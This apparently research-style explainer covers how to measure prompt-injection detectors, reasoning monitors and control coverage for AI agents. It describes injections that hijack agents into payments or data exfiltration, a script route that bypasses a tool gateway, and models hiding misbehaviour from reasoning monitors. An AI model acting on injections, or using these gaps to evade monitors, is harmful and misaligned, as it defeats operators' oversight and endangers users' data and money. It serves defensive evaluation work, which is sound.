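Suppose a test for the office assistant has 100 harmless tool results and ten attacks. Detector A scores five harmless results, all security notices from the IT department, above every attack, and the other 95 below every attack. Each attack outranks 95 of the 100 harmless results, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one flagged notice, so the threshold must be above the other four, and the detector misses all ten attacks. Detector B ranks five attacks above everything harmless and the other five above only 60 of the harmless results.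 Its AUROC is 0.80, but it catches five attacks within the same false-alarm limit.

| | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 0% |
| Detector B | 0.80 | 50% |

The text classifier PIGuard resembles detector A. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.83 for PIGuard on tool results from the AgentDojo benchmark. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the injections and flagged 20.0% of the harmless results. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 2.1% of the injections.

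Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high, since it would mean about 1,000 false alarms a day for the office assistant. But lowering the limit on false alarms can sharply reduce detection. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a probe on a Llama model caught 60.4% of indirect injections when it was allowed to flag 3% of harmless text, but only 20.5% when it was allowed to flag 0.4%. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a text classifier, caught 37.3% at the 0.4% limit.

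The detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the few harmless items with the highest scores. One of Liu's AgentDojo test sets has 585 harmless results, so about six of them determine the threshold. For a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B, the detection rate was 55.3%, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%.

### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool results

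Liu mainly asked whether public benchmark scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. AgentDojo supplies the tool calls that solve each user task. Liu ran these calls with no language model and no attack, which gave 339 tool results from 97 tasks, all certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the environment, ran the same calls again, and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean version. Liu had first tried searching each result for the attack text, but AgentDojo re-wraps long lines, so the search labelled every result containing one of the main attacks as harmless. A detector that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

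The main AgentDojo set has 585 harmless and 432 injected results. For comparison, Liu used two other benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and Liu planted attacks in its product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This gave 1,533 harmless and 584 injected results. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and code, and contributed 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected items. Liu ran 15 detectors released between 2023 and 2026, along with two judges. These are the results for seven of the detectors and one judge:

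| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged, default threshold | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Detection at 1% false alarms: AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
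| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |

Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its tool results. Tasks have 3.5 results on average, so PIGuard blocked well over half of the tasks even though it flagged under a third of the results. It gave the maximum score of 1.00 to one flagged result that only confirmed that a password had changed.

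PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth of 15 on AgentDojo. Liu notes that Mozilla.ai had used BIPIA tasks in 2025 to conclude that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. Detection rates on BIPIA and AgentDojo had a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was only 0.28. False-alarm rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, but false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict false alarms on those benchmarks. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of τ-bench's tool results.

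Liu attributes the detection results to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training set includes 1,116 BIPIA items. The 95.1% in the table comes from other BIPIA attacks produced by the same generator. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. It detected 52.1% of the tool results containing those attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so having seen the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on structured tool results with planted instructions, led both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

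This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Only two of the detectors have enough public training data to audit. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent-style inputs, and it still caught only 20.1% of attacks on AgentDojo, while Prompt Guard 2 did much better without such training.

The average detection rates also don't show which types of attack a detector mostly misses. On BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of injections that ask for some harmless but unrelated task. The next best detector caught 39%, and all the others at most 20%. The Qwen judge caught 61% of the active code attacks but only 1% of the injections that change how the agent answers the user's own question. This difference may be because Liu had asked the judge about unwanted actions.

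All of these detection rates are optimistic because the attacks were static and Liu set each 1% threshold on the same harmless items used for the test, whereas an operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

An email from the IT department that warns staff about prompt injection will contain many of the same words as one. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts of this kind. They selected 872 by topic from public collections of chats and instructions, and the other 600 were written to resemble attacks. A second annotator labeled 200 sampled prompts without seeing the first annotator's labels, and the two agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

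Shire and Kim trained three detectors on their own set of 27,093 prompts and also tested two published injection detectors and two general safety classifiers. The best of the three, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is near 1 only when both are high. The DeBERTa model flagged 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of the public security prompts and 48.1% of the specially written ones.

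A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32.1% of the harmless security prompts at 0.9 or higher. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for their three detectors, over five training runs each. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public security prompts. Vocabulary seems to be part of the cause. A list of keyword rules caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set but flagged 22.9% of the harmless security prompts.

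The usual way to reduce false alarms is to add harmless look-alikes to the training data. Shire and Kim added 419, and DeBERTa's false alarm rate on the specially written prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the public prompts, the rate barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. A developer who tested only on specially written look-alikes would think the problem was solved. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples that resemble the public prompts.

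Kale and Vishwanath had more success with probes, using closely matched examples. They found that a message's position in the conversation and the text lengths were enough to reach an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 on the standard test, without access to the model. A probe could therefore do well by learning where injections usually appear. To the training data, they added the same conversations without the injection, and harmless look-alikes formatted like injections. Across six open models, false alarms on the look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16% in applications the probe was trained on. False alarms also stayed low in new applications, but detection there depended on the model and on how the threshold was set.

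False-alarm rates on security prompts do not predict the rates on ordinary traffic. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 15.2% of Shire and Kim's harmless security prompts but at most 0.6% of Liu's harmless tool results. The first figure is relevant to a company that runs a security help desk, but most other companies will see rates closer to the second.

### Disguises and unfamiliar data

Attackers can disguise an injection by replacing letters with digits, using look-alike characters from other alphabets, or inserting invisible characters. On 405 disguised attacks, Shire and Kim's three detectors caught between 96.5% and 98.8%. The detectors had been trained on the same kinds of disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch new ones. Prompt Guard 2 caught 32.4% of the disguised attacks, but it had caught only 36.9% of the attacks in the ordinary test set.

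DistilBERT, another of the trained detectors, failed in opposite ways on different subjects. It caught 99.2% of attacks written in legal language but flagged about a quarter of harmless legal text. On programming text, it flagged only 2.9% of harmless items but caught 43.5% of attacks. An F1 score averaged over subjects would not show which of these problems an operator has.

Input format also affected false alarms. Shire and Kim wrapped harmless prompts from the security set in JSON, a data format that many tools return, and DeBERTa flagged 71.9% of them. In a separate test without the JSON, they put a prefix that looked like a system instruction before the same prompts, and DeBERTa flagged 91.8%. These prompts were already hard, so both rates should be compared with DeBERTa's 38% on the whole security set. Changing the format can also reduce false alarms. When Liu removed the field names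 from AgentDojo's tool results, PIGuard's false alarms at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection. At a 1% false-alarm rate, though, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the injections.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) show how the best detector changes with the setting. They trained several kinds of detector on the same 694 prompts, then tested them and an existing scanner, LLM Guard, on three unfamiliar sets. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless items.

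| Test set | Best by macro-F1 | Best detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa | RoBERTa with hand-written rules (45.6%) |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious words | Word-frequency model | DeBERTa (35.2%) |
| A standard injection benchmark | Sentence embeddings with hand-written rules | LLM Guard |

No detector came first on both measures in any of the three sets. LLM Guard, the best at 1% false alarms on the standard benchmark, caught no attacks at that rate when the harmless prompts contained suspicious words. The rankings are less reliable than the general pattern, because the training set was small and DeBERTa's 35.2% had a standard deviation of 19 points across three training splits. The tests used prompts rather than tool results, so an operator would have to repeat the comparison on the agent's own data.

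### How much a control lowers ASR

Detector tests do not show how many successful attacks a control prevents, because the model would have ignored some of the injections anyway. An evaluator can measure this by running the whole agent with and without the control and calculating the relative reduction in ASR, which is 1 − (ASR with the control ÷ ASR without it). The reduction is 100% if the control stops every attack that would have succeeded, and 0% if it makes no difference.

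Anthropic's September system card gives both rates for its injection probes in the Shade coding tests:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Relative reduction | Stronger attacker | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, with thinking | 9.26% to 2.05% | 78% | 56.87% to 12.80% | 77% |
| Fable 5, with thinking | 9.70% to 2.42% | 75% | 86.87% to 34.09% | 61% |
| Opus 5, with thinking | 2.68% to 0.39% | 85% | 90.93% to 18.21% | 80% |
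| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 0.3% to 0.09% | 70% | 19.47% to 15.76% | 19% |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 0.15% to 0.20% | −33% | 40.30% to 37.51% | 7% |

The probes seem to stop a little over three quarters of successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 row, whoever the attacker is, but a much smaller share in the Sonnet 5 rows. Under the stronger attacker, the Sonnet 5 reductions are 19% and 7%, each based on well over a thousand successes. The −33% for Sonnet 5 is probably noise, since it comes from about 12 successes without probes and 16 with them. The 78% for Fable 5.1 mostly reflects how well the probes protect the older Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response in the earlier test.

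The same probe can reduce successful attacks by very different amounts on two models. Suppose an attacker makes 800 blatant attempts and 200 subtle ones, and a probe stops 90% of the blatant attempts and 10% of the subtle ones. If a model obeys half of each kind, the probe cuts the successes from 500 to 130, a reduction of 74%. If another model ignores every blatant attempt and obeys half of the subtle ones, the probe cuts the successes from 100 to 90, a reduction of 10%. Without probes, Sonnet 5 resisted the stronger attacker better than the other models did, so this may be part of the explanation. The probes may also differ, since a probe that uses activations has to be fitted to each model.

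The reduction in ASR depends on the model, attacker and task as well as the control. In Anthropic's computer-use test with thinking off, Sonnet 5's ASR fell from 4.86% to 1.04% when probes were on, a 79% reduction, while Opus 5's fell from 3.57% to 3.29%, or 8%. The pattern was reversed in the coding test with the stronger attacker, also with thinking off, where the reduction was 7% for Sonnet 5 and 80% for Opus 5. The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios, but a reversal this large means that an operator can't apply a reduction measured on one kind of task to another, even with the same model.

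The measured effect of an input control also depends on the unit. Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut Opus 5's attempt-level ASR by 80%, but at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios, so scenario-level ASR did not fall. A probe that flagged everything would achieve a 100% reduction on either measure. Anthropic's coding tables give no false-alarm rate or task completion rate for the probes, so they don't show how much the probes disrupted legitimate use.

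### Scoring a batch of retrieved documents

Some agents search a document store and add several results to the context at once. A retrieval risk score combines the risks of these documents into one number:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here rᵢ is the risk of document i, such as its detector score, and wᵢ is its weight, such as its share of the total search relevance. The weights add up to 1.

There is little evidence for this measure. Liu did not test whether batches with higher scores lead to more successful attacks, and neither did Shire and Kim or Akinrele and Gowda. Every error in the detector's risk estimates also carries over into the score. The weights are based on the assumption that less relevant documents are less dangerous, but an injection in the tenth search result can still redirect the agent if the model reads it.

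Averaging can also hide a single high-risk document. If the office assistant retrieves ten equally weighted documents, one with a risk of 0.95 and the others with 0.02, the retrieval risk score is 0.113. Ten documents that each have a risk of 0.15 score higher, at 0.15, although the first batch is more likely to contain an attack. Taking the highest risk in each batch would rank the two correctly. Liu did the same with long inputs to Prompt Guard, splitting them into segments and keeping the highest score. However, this method produces more false alarms. If a detector flags 1% of harmless documents independently, it will flag at least one document in 9.6% of harmless batches of ten.

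## Measuring reasoning controls

An input filter checks the text an agent reads, so it can miss an injection whose wording looks harmless. A reasoning control can catch such an injection because it compares the agent's plan or next step with the user's request. But almost any step could fit a request as vague as "Deal with the supplier mail", so an evaluator has to decide what counts as serving the request before measuring the control.

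*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) settles many cases with the rule that content the agent reads can supply data for the user's goal but cannot authorize a new goal. A supplier's email can supply the amount of an invoice, for example, but it can't authorize the agent to confirm customers' contact details. The rule is less clear for requests such as "Please quote order 4417 in your reply", which the assistant should follow even though it comes from a third party. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) cites an observation from another benchmark, AgentDyn, that most third-party instructions are harmless and helpful in practice. Counting every one that the agent follows as a deviation would therefore make a useful assistant look hijacked.

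### Noticing, adopting and acting

Evaluators can record three things about an agent that has read an injection:

- The agent noticed the injection if its written reasoning identifies the text as an instruction that did not come from the user.
- It adopted the attacker's goal if its written plan includes that goal.
- It acted on the goal if it wrote a tool call or message that serves it, even if another control then blocked the call.

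By this definition, the office assistant acted when it tried to pay the forged invoice, although the payment failed.

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 test sessions and makes sure the assistant reads one injection in each. It notices the injection in 700 of them. This is how often it adopts the attacker's goal and acts on it:

| | Acted | Did not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan includes the attacker's goal | 32 | 28 | 60 |
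| Plan does not include it | 8 | 932 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The noticing rate is 70%, the adoption rate is 6% and the action rate is 4%. The goal-deviation rate, which counts sessions with adoption, action or both, is 6.8% (68 of 1,000).

In eight of the 40 sessions with a harmful call, the plan gave no sign of the attacker's goal. A monitor that reads only the plan would miss these eight (20%) even if it classified every plan correctly. In another 28 sessions, the plan included the goal but the assistant made no harmful call. If the monitor flags only the 60 plans that include the goal, its precision is 100% for detecting adoption of the goal and 53% for detecting harmful action.

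A high noticing rate is weak evidence of security, because an agent can notice an attack and still carry it out. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), an attack contained instructions to find secret keys and upload them, along with a paragraph that imitated the agent's own reasoning. The agent first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, then uploaded them. Agents can also adopt an injected goal without noticing. In a test run that Meta published, an agent was filling a shopping cart when it read a search result containing an instruction to list some saved apartments. It wrote "I see that the user has changed their request" and listed them.

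The action rate can be much higher than the attack success rate (ASR). Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite tests in which simple injections diverted web agents from the user's goal in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's full goal in at most 16%. An operator who saw only the ASR would not know how often the agents were diverted.

### Finding the step where the agent deviated

To undo the damage, an operator also needs to know which steps served the attacker. AgentDrift is a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs with 71,024 steps in total. Each step is labeled as benign, hijacked, the point where an injection entered, or the point where the agent read an injection and refused to follow it.

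These labels allow two further measures. Localization accuracy is the share of runs in which the monitor identifies the step where the injection entered. Span overlap is the number of steps that both the monitor and the label mark as hijacked, divided by the number that either marks. If steps 5 and 6 were hijacked and the monitor marks 6 and 7, the overlap is one step out of three, or 33%.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple classifier that uses only surface features of a run. It caught 55.4% of the attacks overall, but the rate depended heavily on the pattern of the attack:

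| Pattern | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| The agent serves the attacker until the run ends | 88.0% |
| The agent acts on the injection later, after more legitimate steps | 23.1% |
| The agent serves the attacker for one or two steps, then returns to the user's task | 8.2% |

The classifier was deliberately crude, and a single model generated all the runs, so these figures are weak evidence of how a good monitor would do on real sessions. They are still a good reason to report detection separately for each pattern, because an attacker who wants one forged payment does not need to keep the agent busy afterwards.

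### AlignmentCheck

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes Meta's AlignmentCheck, an early reasoning control, as experimental. After each action, a second language model receives the user's request, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the latest action. It decides whether that action pursues a goal the user did not set. Its instructions tell it to assume the action is fine when in doubt. The second model doesn't see tool results, which makes it harder for an injection to reach it as well as the agent, although the agent might repeat the injected text in its reasoning.

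Using Llama 4 Maverick, AlignmentCheck detected over 83% of the attacks in Meta's own benchmark of 300 harmless and 300 malicious scenarios, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. On AgentDojo, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 17.6% to 2.9%, but also reduced utility from 47.7% to 43.1%.

The fall in utility from 47.7% to 43.1% implies a false-alarm rate much higher than 2.5%. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed recorded runs and subtracted any successful harmless run that AlignmentCheck flagged, so the fall means that it flagged about one in ten successful harmless runs. Part of the difference may come from the number of checks, since one false alarm at any step flags the whole run. At the same rate, AlignmentCheck would interrupt about 1,000 of the office assistant's 10,000 daily sessions.

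The ASR figure is also generous to the monitor, because Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if AlignmentCheck flagged the run at any point, even after the harmful action. If the assistant sends money at step 4 and the monitor flags the run at step 6, the operator learns about the theft too late to prevent it. A stricter test would count only flags raised before the first harmful call runs. All the replayed attacks also used the same style of injection.

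With smaller Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters as the monitor, AlignmentCheck still blocked attacks in AgentDojo, but utility fell severely. Verdicts alone can also make a weak monitor look better than it is. In the apartment example, all six Llama models that Meta tried gave the correct verdict, but the smallest model's explanation criticized an earlier product search and never mentioned apartments.

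There is little later evidence. Wizwand's *Malicious activity detection on AgentDojo*, a page of benchmark results, lists a May 2026 result for LlamaFirewall, the package that contains AlignmentCheck and other scanners. LlamaFirewall caught 37 of 38 attacks but raised 21 false alarms, a precision of 63.8%. The other rows on the page imply about 55 harmless cases, so LlamaFirewall flagged roughly 38% of them. The sample is small and the result may not be due to AlignmentCheck, but it also suggests that false alarms are the main problem.

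### PIPETTE

He et al. train the agent to do the checking itself. Before each action, a PIPETTE agent writes down whether the latest tool result contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned call serves a goal the user authorized. Because there is no separate monitor, evaluators can't calculate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate and have to compare the whole agent before and after training.

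The training uses successful attacks on tasks from AgentDyn. The agent gets a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injection, and a smaller one when a language-model judge approves its written checks. A third reward applies to individual tokens. It favors tokens that would be more likely if the model had been told to ignore the injection than if it had been told to follow it. The training can therefore penalize the tokens that led to a hijack without penalizing the rest of the run.

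He and colleagues tested the agents on AgentDojo, whose tasks were not in the training set. The persistent attacker in this table is a search program that rewrites its injection up to 248 times per scenario, using scores from earlier attempts.

| Model | ASR, fixed attacks | Scenarios broken by persistent attacker | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% to 0.5% | – | 61.9% to 64.9% |
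| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% to 0.4% | 17.5% to 2.5% | 40.2% to 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% to 2.2% | 92.5% to 10.0% | 50.5% to 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% to 0.5% | 70.0% to 5.0% | 93.8% to 92.8% |

Utility changed by one to three tasks out of 97, so PIPETTE probably left it about the same. Utility under attack rose from 44.5% to 57.9% for Qwen3-4B with the fixed attacks, but fell from 97.5% to 90.0% for Qwen3.6-27B with the persistent attacker.

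The results against the persistent attacker are impressive but rest on only 40 scenarios. The 10% for GPT-OSS-20B is four scenarios, which is compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 24%. The test was harder than average in one respect, because He and colleagues chose scenarios that simpler attacks had already broken on an unprotected model. But the attacker was weaker than it could have been. It used a 4-billion-parameter model, and its prompts contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, whereas Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. The obvious attack on PIPETTE would present the attacker's goal as a step the user's task requires, and nobody has reported a search aimed at that weakness.

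The written checks reduce attack success less than the design suggests. In one test on Qwen3-4B, 46.2% of attacks succeeded before training. Training on outcomes alone cut this to 3.6%, and adding the written checks cut it to 2.4%. The checks had a larger effect on utility under attack, which rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. They seem to help mainly by getting the agent to continue the user's task after it rejects an injection.

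### More attacks, weaker defence

He and colleagues also compared two automated attackers as sources of training data for Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.75% of the 560 training tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate agent on each collection. The agent trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to break. Its highest ASR across three new attacks was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

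He and colleagues suspect that both collections consist mostly of rewordings of a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both attackers' variety rewards measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could earn its reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To measure the variety of tricks, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack works, then grouped the descriptions into 32 basic strategies. A second model scored, from 0 to 1, how well these strategies explained attacks from outside the collection. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B. PIPETTE's own attacker, which gets a reward for strategies not yet in its collection, reached about 0.6.

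The larger PISmith collection produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, but only the one above showed a large gap, of 19 broken scenarios against 11. The other three differed by one or two scenarios. Size itself doesn't seem to be harmful, because PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and produced the strongest defence in all four settings. The explanation about variety fits these results, though He and colleagues do not claim that variety is the only cause, and they have not checked the scoring model against human judgments. An operator can therefore learn little from a vendor's count of successful attacks about how well the resulting agent will resist new ones.

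### When the reasoning leaves something out

A monitor can use written reasoning only if the reasoning contains signs of what drove the action, and often it doesn't. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li et al., 2026) cites experiments in which hints changed models' answers but the models didn't mention the hints in their reasoning.

OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability evaluations in December 2025 and released part of it publicly in April 2026. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a given property of an agent's behavior from its reasoning. This is less demanding than faithfulness, which requires the reasoning to reflect how the model reached its answer. If a model skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication, its reasoning is not fully faithful, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still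 follow the work.

One type of test runs the same task with and without an added piece of text, called an intervention. For example, the intervention might be an email from a courier company asking the office assistant to prefer its vans. The assistant books this courier in 20 of 100 runs without the email and in 50 of 100 with it. A monitor reads the reasoning from those 50 runs and flags 24 of them as influenced by the email.

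The monitor's raw detection rate, D, is 24/50, or 48%. This may be unfair, because the assistant might have chosen the courier anyway in up to 20 of the runs. OpenAI's score adjusts for this:

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and sensitivity = min(1, D/R)

Here p₁ and p₀ are the rates of the behavior with and without the intervention, so R is the smallest share of the 50 bookings that the email could have caused. In this example, R is 0.6 (30 bookings), so the sensitivity is 0.48/0.6 = 80%.

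Fu and colleagues show that this sensitivity is an upper bound on the share of email-caused bookings that the monitor catches. The share is that high only if all 24 detections fall among the 30 bookings caused by the email. In the worst case, 20 of the detections fall among the bookings that would have happened anyway, and the monitor has caught only four of the 30. The lower bound is max(0, (D + R − 1)/R), or 13%. The same data could therefore come from a good monitor or a nearly useless one. OpenAI researchers published equivalent bounds in October 2026.

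The choice of bound can reverse a conclusion. When Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write more informative reasoning, its score on one set of tasks rose by 12.45 points using the upper bound but fell by 6.22 using the lower. For most prompt injection tests, the two bounds are equal, because an assistant that hasn't seen the injection never takes the injected action, such as sending customers' phone numbers to a stranger. The gap matters for subtler manipulation, such as nudging the assistant's choice of supplier.

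OpenAI's full score, g-mean², also penalizes false alarms. It multiplies the sensitivity by √(s₁s₀), where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. The first share, s₁, covers runs with the intervention but without the behavior, and s₀ covers runs without the intervention. If s₁ is 90% and s₀ is 95% in the courier example, the score is 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.95), or about 0.74.

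Random variation can distort the score too. In one OpenAI evaluation, monitorability appeared to drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that by then the intervention had almost stopped affecting the model, and the score depended mostly on tasks where the intervention seemed to have an effect by chance. They now use 60% of the samples to select tasks with a clear effect and the other 40% to calculate the score.

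In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method. A language model rates whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. This is inexpensive to run and needs no intervention, but reasoning that looks complete can still omit an email that changed the agent's decision.

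Monitorability can get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, although it resists prompt injection better. A monitor's detection rate on an older model may therefore overstate the rate on its successor.

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to hide misbehavior, and OpenAI tries to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning for this reason. PIPETTE applies such pressure directly, since a judge rewards the written checks. A PIPETTE agent may have learned to write "this call serves the user's task" whether or not the call does. Its low ASR is still good evidence that it resists injections, but an operator shouldn't use its written checks as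 independent evidence about a particular session.

### Reading reasoning or judging actions

The main argument for reading reasoning is that it can reveal a problem before any harm occurs and explain an ambiguous action. For example, a reply to a supplier can look routine even when the agent's plan shows that the reply is meant to confirm customers' phone numbers because an email asked for them. Fu and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which monitors caught more cheating when they could read the reasoning as well as the actions and outputs.

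The argument for judging actions alone is that an injection can do damage only through what the agent does. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) describes injections as causing the agent to send messages or make tool calls with permissions it already has. A check on every call and message could catch all 40 harmful sessions in the office assistant example, including the eight with a clean plan. Sometimes the agent writes no reasoning to check. In one AgentDojo run that Meta published, the agent wrote nothing between its tool calls, and AlignmentCheck caught the hijack because of an unexpected web address.

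Action checks can perform very well when the harmful call is clearly unrelated to the request, such as a bank account lookup when the user asked to schedule a meeting. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports that such a check caught 98.6% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate with its default model, GPT-4.1 mini. With the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, it caught none at that rate, despite an AUROC of 0.94. Calls that resemble legitimate work, like the one the supplier email produced, are harder to judge.

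Evaluators can measure how much a particular agent's reasoning helps a monitor by running the same monitor on the same sessions with the reasoning alone, the actions alone, and both. Until they have done so, it is safer to stop an action when the reasoning looks suspicious, but never to approve one just because the reasoning looks clean. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that nobody knows how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given setting.

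### Labels and agreement between graders

All these rates depend on labels. Whether an agent acted is usually the easiest to establish, because a program can check it, as in AgentDojo. Evaluators still have to decide whether to count partial attacks. *AgentArmor* (2025) uses a language model to sort runs, with a "half attack" label for runs in which the agent carries out only part of the injected task. If 15 of the office assistant's 40 harmful sessions were partial attacks, the action rate would be 4% if they were counted and 2.5% if they were not.

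Measuring noticing and adoption requires someone to interpret the reasoning. For example, "The supplier wants us to confirm some phone numbers" could be a summary of the email or the start of a plan. Using a language model as the grader is cheap, but it may make the same mistakes as the monitor under test. Pinjari and Saint-Germain avoided some of this problem by deciding the labels before generating each run. They then screened the runs with a language-model judge and audited 1,200 by hand. The judge was unreliable because it misclassified harmless content that resembled an attack.

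Evaluators should therefore have at least two people label a sample independently and report how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when adoption is rare. Suppose two graders each find 60 adoptions in the 1,000 sessions, but only 40 are the same sessions. They agree on 96% of all sessions but on only half of the 80 that either marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

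Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned labels at random in the same proportions. In this example pₑ is 0.887, so kappa is about 0.65. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For comparison, Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a kappa of 0.82 for a dataset of coding agents that misbehaved without any injection.

The adoption rate in this example is 4% if both graders have to agree and 8% if either is enough. Their disagreement also makes a monitor's score harder to interpret, because a monitor that copied one grader's labels perfectly would have a detection rate of only 67% when scored against the other's.

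## Coverage of an agent's actions

Coverage is the share of actions or routes that a control can check. It does not measure whether the control decides correctly. In the office assistant example, a check on every tool call and message could have caught all 40 harmful sessions, but only if every action had passed through it. If a control checks a share C of the harmful actions and blocks a share D of those it checks, it blocks C × D of all harmful actions. A control that decides perfectly but checks only 30% of harmful actions still lets the other 70% through.

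Suppose the operator of the office assistant installs a gateway, a program that inspects every call to the tool servers, which provide the mail, database and payment tools. The assistant can also run short scripts, which it uses to tidy up spreadsheets. A planted email gets it to write a script that reads an exported customer list and sends it to the attacker's server over its own network connection. The script makes no tool-server call, so the gateway doesn't inspect the transfer and its log shows no sign of it. An evaluator who tested the gateway only on tool calls could accurately report a detection rate of 100%.

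### Checked, bypassed and prevented

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, sort an agent's actions into three outcomes:

- A checked action crosses a point where the control applies its policy, whether the control then allows or denies it.
- A bypassed action takes effect without crossing any such point.
- A prevented action fails because something outside the policy blocks its route, such as a firewall that refuses all direct connections.

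A firewall would have blocked the script without checking whether it was harmful. It would also have blocked a harmless script that downloads exchange rates. Prevention therefore shouldn't count as coverage, but it is clearly better than a bypass, so evaluators need to report separate numbers for coverage, prevention and bypasses.

Coverage doesn't guarantee that a control can stop an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation (evaluating an action) from enforcement (blocking or changing it). An operator can trial a control in a mode that only logs what it would have decided. *ZeroGate* (2026) points out that such a trial can reveal missing connections but can't show that the control prevents harm.

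### Fifteen routes and eight placements

guardscope is a framework for measuring coverage, published in November 2026. Toyoda and colleagues first listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. Three are calls to tool servers, over the web protocol HTTP or over two kinds of local channel. The others include shell commands, direct network connections, work handed to another agent, and jobs left for later. They then described eight placements: no control at all, three gateway arrangements, three arrangements based in the harness, and one in the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which carries out file, network and process operations for every program.

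This is what three of the placements should be able to check, according to their analysis:

| | Gateway | Harness permission checks | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes checked | 1 | 5 | 13 |
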